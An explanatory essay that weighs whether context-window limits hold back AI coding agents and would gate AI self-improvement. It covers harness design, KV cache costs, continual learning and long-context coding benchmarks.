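# Do context limits hold back AI coding agents and AI self-improvement?

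## Context windows, coding agents and the question

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and continues based on the results. The model can take only a fixed amount of text into account at once, and this amount is called its context window. Some writers hold that this limit is the main thing still separating coding agents from professional engineers, and that removing it would let AI systems improve themselves very quickly, since they are themselves software. This argument combines several questions that need separate evidence.

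Language models process text in tokens, which may be single characters, whole short words or pieces of long ones. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and input and output generally share it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

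Early generative models could process 8,000 tokens at a time and later ones 32,000 or 128,000, according to Google's *Long context*. In May 2024 Google announced a two-million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at first only for selected developers, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of "the ultimate goal of infinite context", according to CNET's *Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro Will Have 2 Million Tokens* (2024). The leading models of late 2026 have about half that. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four of its latest models, from Claude Fable 5.2, for the most demanding work, to the cheap and fast Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched on 18 November 2026, can handle up to one million tokens of input and output combined, according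 to the model card described in NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

### What a coding agent sends to the model

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness, the software around the model, must resend any information the model needs about the task, the files and its own earlier steps. The harness also provides the model's tools, runs the commands the model writes, and selects what enters the context window.

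Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers tax twice. The first request contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, perhaps a page of notes about the project, and the programmer's complaint. The model responds with a command to search the code for the word "tax". The harness runs the search, adds the command and its results to the record, and sends the whole record back to the model. The model's next command opens a file, which adds 600 lines of code to the record, or about 6,000 tokens at ten tokens a line. The model then edits the code and runs the tests, which print a long error log. The log and the model's own remarks are also added to the record, which keeps growing unless the harness removes something.

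The total number of tokens a coding agent sends to the model grows faster than people expect. *More Context, More Cost?* (Eisele, 2026) follows twenty requests, the first of 10,000 tokens and each later one 10,000 tokens longer. The last request contains 200,000 tokens, but the twenty together come to 2.1 million because each request resends the earlier material, which is also why long sessions are expensive. At the same pace, GPT-6 Astra would reach its input limit at the 93rd request, which leaves ample room for a repair of a few dozen steps but not for a feature that takes several hundred.

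The usable window can also be smaller than the one listed on the developer's page. Android Authority reported that chats in Google's Gemini app had a smaller window than the model, although some users found the full window in Google's AI Studio. Coding tools have their own settings, and Eisele warns that the defaults he found in his copy of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can differ between accounts and sessions.

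When the record no longer fits in the context window, the harness has a few options, all imperfect. The crudest is truncation, which drops the oldest messages. But those messages contain the programmer's instructions, so a poorly designed harness can delete the instructions and keep the error logs.

Compaction is the more careful remedy. The harness replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary, often written by the model itself. In the tax example, 150,000 tokens of searching and testing might shrink to a page recording that the fault is probably in the checkout module, that a fix in the invoice module did not help, and that two tests still fail. The agent can carry on from that page, but the page is only as good as the summariser's guess about what will matter. If the summary leaves out why the invoice fix failed, and that reason becomes important forty steps later, the agent has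 to discover it again or repeat the mistake.

The agent can also start a fresh session with a short handover note. Edited files, tests and version history stay on disk, where the new session can read them. The main loss is the agent's reasoning, including why it chose its approach and which others it had ruled out.

### A code base that does not fit

Harnesses also try to keep the window from filling by loading only what the task seems to need. On a large project they have to. At an assumed ten tokens (40 characters) a line, a code base of 500,000 lines comes to five million tokens, five times the window of a current model. Google equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of 80 characters each, or twenty tokens a line, which would make the same code base ten million tokens. Real code has many short and blank lines, so most projects are probably closer to ten tokens a line than twenty.

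Even on the lower figure, an agent with a one-million-token window could hold at most a fifth of the code. In practice it would hold less, because instructions, history and the answer also take up room. If half the window goes to code, the agent can hold 50,000 of the 500,000 lines, so it must choose what to read. It searches for names, opens the files that match, follows the calls from one file to the next and stops when it seems to have enough. This works well much of the time, but it fails when a change breaks an assumption in a file that the agent never opened because nothing in its search led there.

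A window of five or ten million tokens would remove the choice for this code base, but not for the largest ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) draws on results from repositories of millions to tens of millions of lines, and ten million lines would be 100 million tokens. Jarmak observes that at that scale neither the agent nor the human reviewer inspects the whole system.

That observation complicates the comparison with engineers. An engineer who works on a code base of 500,000 lines also keeps only part of it in mind and opens files as needed, much as the agent does. But she has a rough map of the code, built up over months, and knows which parts are fragile and whom to ask about the rest. Her advantage may come less from how much she can look at in one go than from what she remembers from months of earlier work.

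### Size, use and memory

People who complain about "the context limit" can mean different things. One is the size of the window, a number listed in the model's specifications.

How well the model uses what is in the window also matters. Google says that its models can find a single fact in a long input with up to 99% accuracy in many cases, but that accuracy drops when a request calls for several facts at once. Someone who needed 100 facts at 99% accuracy would likely have to send 100 separate requests. Programming usually requires combining several facts. To change a function safely, an agent has to connect its definition, its callers, its tests and perhaps an instruction from the start of the session. Researchers define a model's effective context length as the longest input at which it still meets a chosen level of accuracy on a given task, so the figure varies with the task and the accuracy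 chosen. The fall in accuracy as the input grows is called context rot, and it can begin long before the window is full.

Models with nearly the same context window can differ greatly in how well they reason over long inputs, and their specification pages alone would not show this. On GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens, Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2%, according to NDTV Profit. GPT-6 Astra, whose window is slightly larger, scored 71.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Both figures come from coverage of Google's own launches, and the input lengths may not match exactly, so the size of the gap deserves little weight.

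The remaining limit is the lack of lasting memory between sessions. For example, Google put a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, in Gemini's context window. Google reports that Gemini then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. But Gemini loses this ability when the session ends and needs the materials again in the next one, while the person remembers some of the language.

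The usual substitute is external memory, which consists of notes, logs or files outside the window that the agent can search or reread. Anthropic claims that its model Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its work with its own notes. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is a developer's report about a game rather than software, but if it holds up, the benefit of external memory depends heavily on the model using it. A more ambitious goal is continual learning, in which a system retains knowledge and skills it acquires after deployment, whether in text or in the model itself.

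The differences matter because they call for different remedies. An agent on a week-long project might, on Friday, ignore a decision that the team made on Monday. A larger window would help only if it held the whole week's record and the model found the decision among several thousand pages. One line in a notes file might work as well, provided the agent wrote it on Monday and reads it on Friday.

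### From better agents to self-improvement

The second half of the argument is much older than coding agents. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Recursive self-improvement, a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised, means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones.

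AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to build, and help from the newest systems cuts this to nine months, where it stays. This is a useful speedup, but the pace is then steady again. In an intelligence explosion, the build time would keep falling, say from nine months to six and then to three, without human effort growing any faster.

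Good's starting point was also far more demanding than anything in the argument about context. His machine surpasses everyone at everything. The modern version starts from a machine that equals professional engineers at software, and has to get the rest of the way by some other route. Written out, it makes three claims:

1. Context limits hold agents back on software tasks (the bottleneck claim).
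2. Lifting those limits would make agents the equals of professional engineers (the parity claim).
3. Agents of that quality would bring rapid self-improvement (the take-off claim).

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. Google says that agents keep track of their work in text, and that too little information about the world and the goal limits their reliability, which is close to the bottleneck claim. This is plausible, but Google sells models with long context windows and so has a commercial interest in the claim. The best test is an experiment that holds the model and the task fixed and varies only the length of the input, the size of the window, or access to memory. Comparing older models with newer ones gives weaker evidence, since newer models usually differ in many other ways. The fault may also lie outside the model. In her review of research and practitioners'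 records, Jarmak found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system, for instance in the test environment or in the way the harness retrieves files. An observer could easily mistake a bad file search for a context window that is too small.

The parity claim is much stronger, because it requires context to be the last important limit on agents, not just one of several. One way to test it is to compare agents with engineers on tasks that fit easily in the context window. If agents still do worse, they lack something that a larger window will not supply. Records of long projects test the opposite case, where an engineer's accumulated knowledge should matter most. Both comparisons depend heavily on what "equal" means. Jarmak opens with an agent whose change passes its tests and reaches a reviewer as a tidy list of edits, although the record may not show whether the tests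 exercised the relevant behaviour or whether another run would end the same way. An engineer's colleagues would expect answers to both questions.

Informed people disagree widely about the take-off claim. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months away, and that systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field would follow by 2030 or sooner. Salvaggio, who reports the prediction, rejects the reasoning behind such forecasts. He argues that computers can check many coding answers automatically and that developers train models on such checkable tasks, so progress in coding need not carry over to the other abilities needed to improve an AI system. His essay is an opinion piece, but the objection is serious and can be partly tested. The relevant evidence is how much AI systems have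 sped up AI research, and what economic models imply about an activity in which coding becomes fast but experiments and computing hardware do not.

Even if context limits are not a bottleneck, rapid self-improvement could still be likely, because agents may be able to reach it with the context windows they already have.

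## Why context is limited and what a longer one would allow

Every token in the context window takes computation to read, and it takes up computer memory for as long as the model keeps working with it. These demands are a large part of why the leading models' windows stop at about a million tokens. They also determine whether windows could grow enough to replace the lasting memory that agents lack.

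### What a long input costs

Current language models use a mechanism called attention. As the model reads a token, each of its attention layers computes three lists of numbers from it: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes the information to look for in earlier tokens, the key describes the information this token contains, and the value is that information itself. The model compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. This is how details from the definition of a tax function can influence what a coding agent does with a call to that function perhaps 80,000 tokens later.

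The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the input's length, so an input ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. A thousand tokens make about 500,000 pairs, and a million tokens make about 500 billion.

Memory is the other cost. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Computing them afresh every time would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. The model's design fixes how much space each token takes:

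bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 counts keys and values, since the cache holds both. A head is one of several parallel attention computations in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) applies the formula to Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number. The result is 327,680 bytes per token, or about a third of a megabyte. A million tokens would take 328 GB, which is more than four Nvidia H100 chips hold, and the model itself needs another 140 GB. A second user with a different million tokens would need a further 328 GB.

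The chips also have to reread the cache for each new token. According to *SPHERICAL KV* (2026), moving this data often limits writing speed more than the calculations do, typically once the context passes a few thousand tokens. In the Llama example, writing a 1,000-token answer to a million-token input would require reading about 328 terabytes.

Newer designs shrink the cache. Llama-3-70B already saves memory by sharing eight sets of keys and values among its 64 attention heads. DeepSeek-V3 stores keys and values in a compressed form that takes 57 times less space than the full version, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). Qwen3.6-27B keeps a growing cache in only 16 of its 64 layers and needs 65,536 bytes per token, a fifth of Llama's figure, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that merges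 the entries of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, uses only a selection of them. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also shares entries between layers and stores them as four-bit numbers. Savings like these make a million tokens practical. But sharing heads or compressing each entry only reduces the memory needed per token, and the cache still doubles when the input doubles.

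OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their leading models, but the delay before a model starts to answer offers a clue to them. The research organisation Epoch AI measured this delay for inputs of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It rose faster than input length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra, as full attention would predict, and almost exactly in proportion to input length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Extending Epoch's fitted curves to ten million tokens gives a wait of about 19 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and just over two minutes for Sonnet 5. Epoch treats such extrapolations as a stress test because nobody has measured these models at that length. The curve can also flatten between versions. Its quadratic part was 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol.

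Cost may limit context more than the window itself does. OpenAI charges double for input once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. By default, Codex compacts its history before reaching that point, so it normally uses about a quarter of the window its models offer. Senior OpenAI employees have publicly advised against raising this default. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may think longer contexts are often unnecessary, or that the savings make up for any loss in performance. Anthropic charges the same rate per token at any length, but resending 900,000 stored tokens to Claude Opus 5 still costs 45 cents per request. Three hundred such requests would cost $135, not counting the model's output.

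### Windows have stopped growing

Context windows have clearly stopped growing at their earlier rate, at least in the models people use for serious programming. Epoch AI fitted a trend to models whose windows were among the ten longest at the time of their release, and found growth of about 30 times a year from mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50 times. The data ended in June 2025, shortly after Meta released Llama 4 Scout with a window of ten million tokens. If growth had continued at 30 times a year, the longest windows would now hold around two billion tokens, and even at ten times a year they would hold about 400 million. The leading models still have windows of about one million tokens.

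A model can lose accuracy on inputs far shorter than its listed context window. Epoch estimates that Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on two long-input tests fell to 80% with only about 460 tokens of input.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless sees no fundamental obstacle to longer contexts. In a February 2026 interview, Patel said that context windows had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since. Amodei replied that longer contexts are an engineering problem. A developer has to train the model on longer inputs and have enough memory for the KV cache when serving it, and a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. He may be right that no new idea is needed, but an engineering problem can stay unsolved for years if the solution costs more than customers will pay.

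### The case for contexts of billions of tokens

Epoch AI has made the fullest argument that overcoming context limits would matter. It expects two large benefits if hardware and algorithms made it practical for a model to take in ten billion tokens. The model could learn on the job by keeping its whole work history in context, and developers could train it on much longer tasks.

The learning argument for longer context starts from models' lack of lasting memory between sessions. A model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay fixed after release, so it keeps anything it learns later only until the session ends. If a session could last for months, the model could keep what it learned for that long, which would be continual learning without any change to the weights.

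The context length this requires depends on how the agent records its work. For screen recordings, Epoch assumes 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots a second, so a million tokens last 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. Ten billion tokens last 231 days of round-the-clock recording, which matches Epoch's figure of eight months. At 40 hours a week, they would last more than two and a half years, so Epoch's estimate is quite cautious.

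For text, Epoch assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks at the speed of speech for six hours, which adds 60,000. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. This counts every day as a working day, and with 240 working days the total would be 24 million.

The table combines these assumptions with the KV cache sizes of the two open models above. The cache figures are for a single user.

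| Context length | As screen recording | As text, at 100,000 tokens a day | Cache, Llama-3-70B | Cache, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days | 328 GB | 66 GB |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days | 3.3 TB | 0.7 TB |
| 35 million | 19 hours | about a year | 11.5 TB | 2.3 TB |
| 10 billion | 231 days | about 275 years | 3,300 TB | 655 TB |

For a year of work recorded as text, Llama's cache would fill about 140 H100 chips and Qwen's about 29. This is expensive, but a few more savings of the kind described above would make it affordable. For ten billion tokens, Llama's cache would fill about 41,000 chips and Qwen's 8,000, all for one worker. So the case for learning through context is much stronger if text can capture what the worker needs to know. Text can often do this for programming, since code, error messages and discussions of changes are already text.

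Epoch also argues that longer contexts would help with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training makes the behaviour behind the successful ones more likely. To learn to run a three-month research project this way, a model would have to attempt such projects from start to finish. Successes would be rare at first, so it would need many attempts, each producing a very long record. Long contexts would also help a model check long answers and create new training tasks.

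Epoch names cost as one drawback and notes that Google DeepMind held back a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for that reason. Long training tasks also slow down research. If each attempt takes three weeks, researchers get at most 17 successive rounds of results a year, however many attempts they run in parallel. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called this problem "the strongest case for long timelines". This problem especially weakens the take-off claim, because the long tasks that would teach an AI system to do research are also the slowest to learn from.

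### Knowledge that is not in the code

Epoch presents longer contexts as an opportunity. Some programmers go further and think context is the main thing agents lack. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, by a programmer with almost 15 years of experience, calls context the biggest issue, both the size of the window and what goes into it.

The essay describes several kinds of knowledge that an engineer picks up at work and rarely writes down. She may know that three people have tried to change a certain module and that each attempt went badly. She may remember a product decision from a meeting that left no record, or know that another team will object to an otherwise sensible change. She has a sense of how much slower a page may load in exchange for simpler code. She also has a rough idea of what the company plans to build next year, so she can write today's code to suit it.

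Together, this knowledge makes up what the author calls a growing theory of the code, the product and the organisation. An engineer asked to write down everything she knows would leave out much of it, because she recalls it only when a task requires it. An agent without this theory fills the gaps with guesses. Many of them are good, but over time the code collects small patches that each solve one problem and fit badly together.

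Patel reached a similar conclusion from trying to use language models for podcast production. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, while models keep the abilities they start with. He compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom leaves after her first mistake. The next student has only written notes about what went wrong, and even very good notes would not let a beginner play Charlie Parker.

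But Patel made an exception for software. He expected text summaries to be brittle outside programming, which he described as very text-based. In the interview with Amodei, he suggested that coding agents had advanced so fast because the code base itself serves as a memory outside the model. Amodei agreed that reading the code can replace much of what a new employee spends months learning, and said that unfamiliarity with the code base was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Amodei has a commercial interest in this view, and many code bases do not fit in the context window. Still, Patel is a leading advocate of the view that AI needs lasting memory, and he regards programming as the job where its absence matters least, which counts against the bottleneck claim.

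### How well the replies hold up

One reader of *Why Software Automation Is Hard* objected with the example of a team of a dozen engineers, all but one of whom leave. The replacements know nothing of the old meetings, make wrong assumptions, and have only one busy colleague to ask. Companies do recover from losses like this, the reader argued, so unwritten knowledge can't be an insuperable obstacle. The author agreed that recovery was possible but thought such a company might need two years to regain its competence.

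This reply refutes the idea that agents can never learn what nobody wrote down. People reconstruct such knowledge from the code, from colleagues and from their own mistakes, and an agent could do the same. But the reply depends on the replacements remembering what they learn. After six months, a new engineer knows which module to leave alone, while an agent that starts every session afresh has to find out each time unless someone has written it down.

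That makes notes the more important issue. The same reader said that if he lost his long-term memory every night but could keep a million words of notes, he would still make a lot of progress in his job as a software engineer. The author replied that an agent's notes would be less useful, more like the last million words it happened to write. Another reader pointed out that agents can choose what to keep, and the author agreed but said they do not do it very well.

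Most of the essay's examples favour the readers. "Three attempts to change this module have failed, for these reasons" fits in a short note, and so does a decision from a meeting. A sense of how to weigh speed against simplicity is harder to put into words, but a dozen past decisions with their reasons would convey a good part of it. The saxophone comparison is also weaker for programming, because Patel's students have never played, whereas a coding model has already learned to program in training. The model is more like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who can learn much of what she needs from the sheet music and a page about what the bandleader likes.

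As with compaction, it is hard to know what to write down. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel reports that Claude Code would often undo a hard-to-find optimisation because the summary of the earlier session left out the reason for it. *When Memories Get Good* argues that newer models are becoming better at using notes, and that older ones tended to bring them up when they were irrelevant. This is partly one user's impression, and controlled experiments on memory methods are a better guide. For now, the notes reply seems right about what notes could hold but too optimistic about how reliably agents write and use them.

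Another reader challenged the importance of window size by asking for an example of a software project that would be too hard to break into million-token pieces, even for a much smarter model. Nobody in the discussion named one. That proves little, but there is good reason to expect examples to be rare. People built today's large systems even though no engineer can keep a million tokens of code in mind at once. They divided the work into parts small enough for one person or team, so a workable division usually exists.

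Dividing the work requires knowing how the parts of the system depend on each other. Suppose an agent has to change how a large system stores customer addresses. Each edit may need only a few files, but someone has to know that the invoicing, shipping and fraud-detection code all depend on the old format, and that the fraud team relies on an undocumented quirk of it. An agent can discover some of this by searching. The rest depends on what experienced engineers remember about the system. So the reply is a good answer to the claim that the window is too small, but a weaker answer to the claim that agents lack lasting knowledge of the system.

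The author guessed that a window of 10 to 100 million well-chosen tokens might capture 95 to 99% of the important context, but called this "just spitballing" and had become less sure that size would solve the problem. The range is at least plausible, since six months of an engineer's reading and thinking is about 12 million tokens on Epoch's assumptions. But a window of that size would still be empty on the first day, and unrecorded meetings would be missing from it. The author expects that even an agent capable of continual learning could need months, and help from its human colleagues, to build up what an experienced engineer knows.

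### Learning in the weights

An agent could also learn by changing its weights, as it did in training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network stores its knowledge across many shared weights, so adjusting them for something new can abruptly erase something old, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can mix old material into the new training, or add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, but the added weights only suit small updates. In Nested Learning, a Google research project, some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly to reduce forgetting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this approach probably only makes the model forget a little less.

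Continually updating a model's weights can also make it more expensive to run. Patel points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a provider runs a model efficiently only when thousands of requests share the same weights. He estimates that a single user with a personal version could need more than 100 times as much computing power per request. A large company could share one version among its many agents, but for an individual programmer a long context or a good notes file may well remain cheaper.

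If continual learning worked well, copies of one model could do thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned. Patel thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite rapidly without further advances in algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this would happen more slowly if learning efficiently from few examples took a lot of computing power. Patel himself expected gradual progress. In December 2025 he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and that the first company to make headway would probably not get far ahead of the others.

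Greenblatt also doubted that memory was the main thing holding coding agents back. In mid-2025 they still did worse than people who had three hours for a task, which he blamed mostly on confusion and poor judgement. A three-hour task doesn't require months of accumulated knowledge, so a lack of lasting memory could hardly explain the gap. Agents have improved a lot since then, so his example is out of date, but the same comparison can be made for the tasks that agents fail today.

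Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, disagreed with Patel about the order of events. He expects AI systems to become superhuman programmers first and then speed up AI research, which would produce continual learning much sooner than people could alone. If he is right, the take-off claim depends on whether agents with a million tokens of context and a folder of notes can already do enough of the research, not on lifting context limits beforehand.

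## Tests that lengthen the input

To test how well a model uses a long input, researchers give it more and more text and check how often it still answers correctly. In the best-controlled experiments, the question stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the added text. In others, the questions change too, which makes a drop in accuracy much harder to interpret.

### Finding a fact in a long text

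Early tests hid a single sentence, the "needle", in a long text and asked the model to find it. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes a programming version in which the developers inserted a very simple function at various places in a large code base. Their model could reproduce the function in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

Harder tests soon showed that this was a low standard. *Lost in the Middle*, from 2023, found that models are worse at using a fact in the middle of a long input than one at the beginning or the end. RULER, from 2024, combined 13 kinds of task, including some that require gathering several pieces of information. Jarmak notes that only about half of the 17 models tested performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens, although all had advertised windows at least that long. She also cites a 2024 study by Leng and colleagues, who had 20 models answer questions from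 retrieved documents. For most of the leading models, accuracy stopped improving at around 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, depending on the model, they refused to answer, repeated themselves or failed to follow instructions.

NoLiMa, from 2025, removed a shortcut in the needle tests, which models could pass largely by matching words. Suppose a long text contains the sentence "Maria lives next to the Eiffel Tower". The question "Who lives next to the Eiffel Tower?" repeats most of its words, which makes the sentence easy to find. The question "Who lives in Paris?" shares only the word "lives", so the model has to connect Paris with the tower to pick out the sentence from thousands of unrelated ones. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites NoLiMa as evidence that models retrieve a passage less reliably when it shares few words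 with the question. Programmers' requests often share few words with the relevant code. If a programmer reports that customers pay tax twice, the bug may be in a function whose name and comments never mention tax.

In the same year Chroma, a company that makes search databases, tested 18 models for its report *Context Rot* and found that their answers became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

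### The same problem with more padding

Many of these failures could have occurred simply because the model did not find the relevant passage. Du and colleagues tested whether accuracy still falls when the model does find it. They took short problems that models usually solve, including school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and small programming tasks, and split each one into the question and the information needed to answer it. They put the information first, then up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays, then the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

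When the input was padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without the padding. Its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which should distract a model far less. In one example, the model had to add 46 to a variable whose value was 100. Without padding, it answered 146. With 25,000 blank tokens before the question, it correctly computed that the variable equalled 100, but a few lines later wrote that it did not have the variable's value.

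Moving the information to just before the question did not remove the loss. In the strictest test, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the padding, so it could use only the text of the original short problem. Only the distance between the information and the question changed. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's score still fell from 97% to 47% on adding three variables from a list of 50, and from 57% to 7% on programming problems. Du and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias towards certain positions in the input. If that is the cause, training on longer inputs should help, which would fit Amodei's view that long context is an engineering problem.

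The larger commercial models did much better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 3 percentage points on programming, 7 on school mathematics, and none on adding variables. Gemini 2.0 lost 2 points on programming and gained 6 on mathematics. Claude's results are hard to use because its figures for adding variables and programming are identical, probably from a copying mistake. The researchers also did not measure exact recitation in the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite. So the claim that longer input hurts performance even with perfect retrieval is based on only two small open models.

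As a simple remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant information, then gave it only that copy and the question in a new request. When the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays as padding, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, the other small model, on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without padding. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER. A model with this weakness benefits more from a short, well-chosen input than from a larger window. A coding harness provides this kind of input when it searches a code base and loads only a few functions into a fresh session.

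### Long inputs of code

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real programming. Its bug-fixing test used bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each prompt contained a report, the files that the project's developers had changed to fix the bug, and enough randomly chosen files from the same project to reach the intended length. The model had to write the fix from this one prompt, and the fix counted only if it passed all the tests for that bug. A second test asked multiple-choice questions about whole projects, leaving out any that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code.

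The table gives the results, in per cent, for the two models that fixed the most bugs.

| Input length in tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bugs fixed | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bugs fixed | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions answered | 65.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 66.6 | – | – |
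| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions answered | 75.2 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

In these tests, a model's effective context length depends heavily on the task and the standard. If the standard is fixing at least 20% of the bugs, Claude's effective context length is 32,000 tokens and Gemini's is 256,000. If the standard is 10%, the lengths are 128,000 and 512,000. If the task is answering questions and the standard is at least 65% correct, both models meet it at every length tested.

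The difference between the two tasks makes sense, because a model choosing from four options can often succeed with a rough understanding of the project, or by luck, whereas one wrong line can ruin a fix. Some models fixed few or no bugs at any length. GPT-4.1 answered 80% of the questions correctly at a million tokens but never fixed more than 2% of the bugs, even at 32,000 tokens. Llama 4 Scout answered 76% correctly at a million tokens and fixed no bugs. Scout's score on the questions also contrasts sharply with Epoch AI's very low estimate of how much text it can use.

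Claude's score fell from 29% to 3%, but the last part of that fall, from 15% to 3%, may be weak evidence of how well Claude uses a long input. Rando and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a window of 256,000 tokens, while *LONGCODEU* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists it with 200,000. Prompts at the 256,000 level contained an average of 62 files of about 4,200 tokens each, or roughly 260,000 tokens. If the smaller window is correct, many of these prompts would not have fit. The earlier drop from 29% to 15% doesn't have this problem.

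Li and colleagues tested nine models on eight skills that programming requires, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 116 projects created after June 2024 to reduce the chance that the models had seen the code in training. They report that performance fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens and was weakest on relationships between functions, such as finding the existing functions a new feature would need to call. Qwen2.5-Coder could copy out a planted function at any point in its window, but on one of these relationship tasks, finding functions similar to a described requirement, its score fell from 50.9 out of 100 on inputs under 8,000 tokens to 8.5 on the longest ones.

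But the decline depended heavily on the model. In one task, models had to find the lines in a given function that change a given variable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 92 on the shortest inputs to 23 on the longest, while GPT-4o's fell only from 92 to 87.

### When longer inputs are also harder

GPT-4o's score for listing every function in the input fell from 85 to 31 as the input got longer. Longer code usually contains more functions to list, so the task also got harder, and a person would probably make more mistakes too. We can't tell from the two scores how much of the fall came from length and how much from the harder task.

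LongCodeBench has the same problem, though less obviously. Its bug-fixing test draws on 12 projects at the shortest length, then 11, 11, 10, 10 and 7 as the length increases. These add up to 61, the total number of projects in the test, so no project appears at more than one length. Each length therefore has different bugs, and bugs in large projects may well be harder to fix.

This effect could be large. Suppose a model fixes 40% of easy bugs and 5% of hard ones, however long the input is. If 70% of the bugs at 32,000 tokens are easy but only 30% of those at 128,000 are, the model's score falls from 29.5% to 15.5%. That fall almost exactly matches Claude's, even though length has no effect in this example.

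Gemini's results make this explanation unlikely in Claude's case. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on the same bugs and fixed 23% at 32,000 tokens and 22% at 128,000. The bugs in the longer inputs therefore can't have been much harder in general, so Claude probably lost accuracy because of the length. Above 256,000 tokens, Gemini's rate also fell, to 12% and then 7%, and no other model fixed enough bugs at any length to show whether harder bugs or longer inputs caused the drop.

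*WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with agents, is even easier to misread. It gave agents a Java project with a planted bug, a description of the type of bug, and its location. The agents had to write a test that made the bug visible. The paper measures the length of an "execution context" by the number of different functions that the program runs in an existing test that reaches the bug, not by tokens. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4, succeeded in 80% of cases with short contexts (1 to 40 functions) and 52% of cases with long ones (121 to 150 functions). Because length here isn't measured in tokens, this drop doesn't by itself show context rot.

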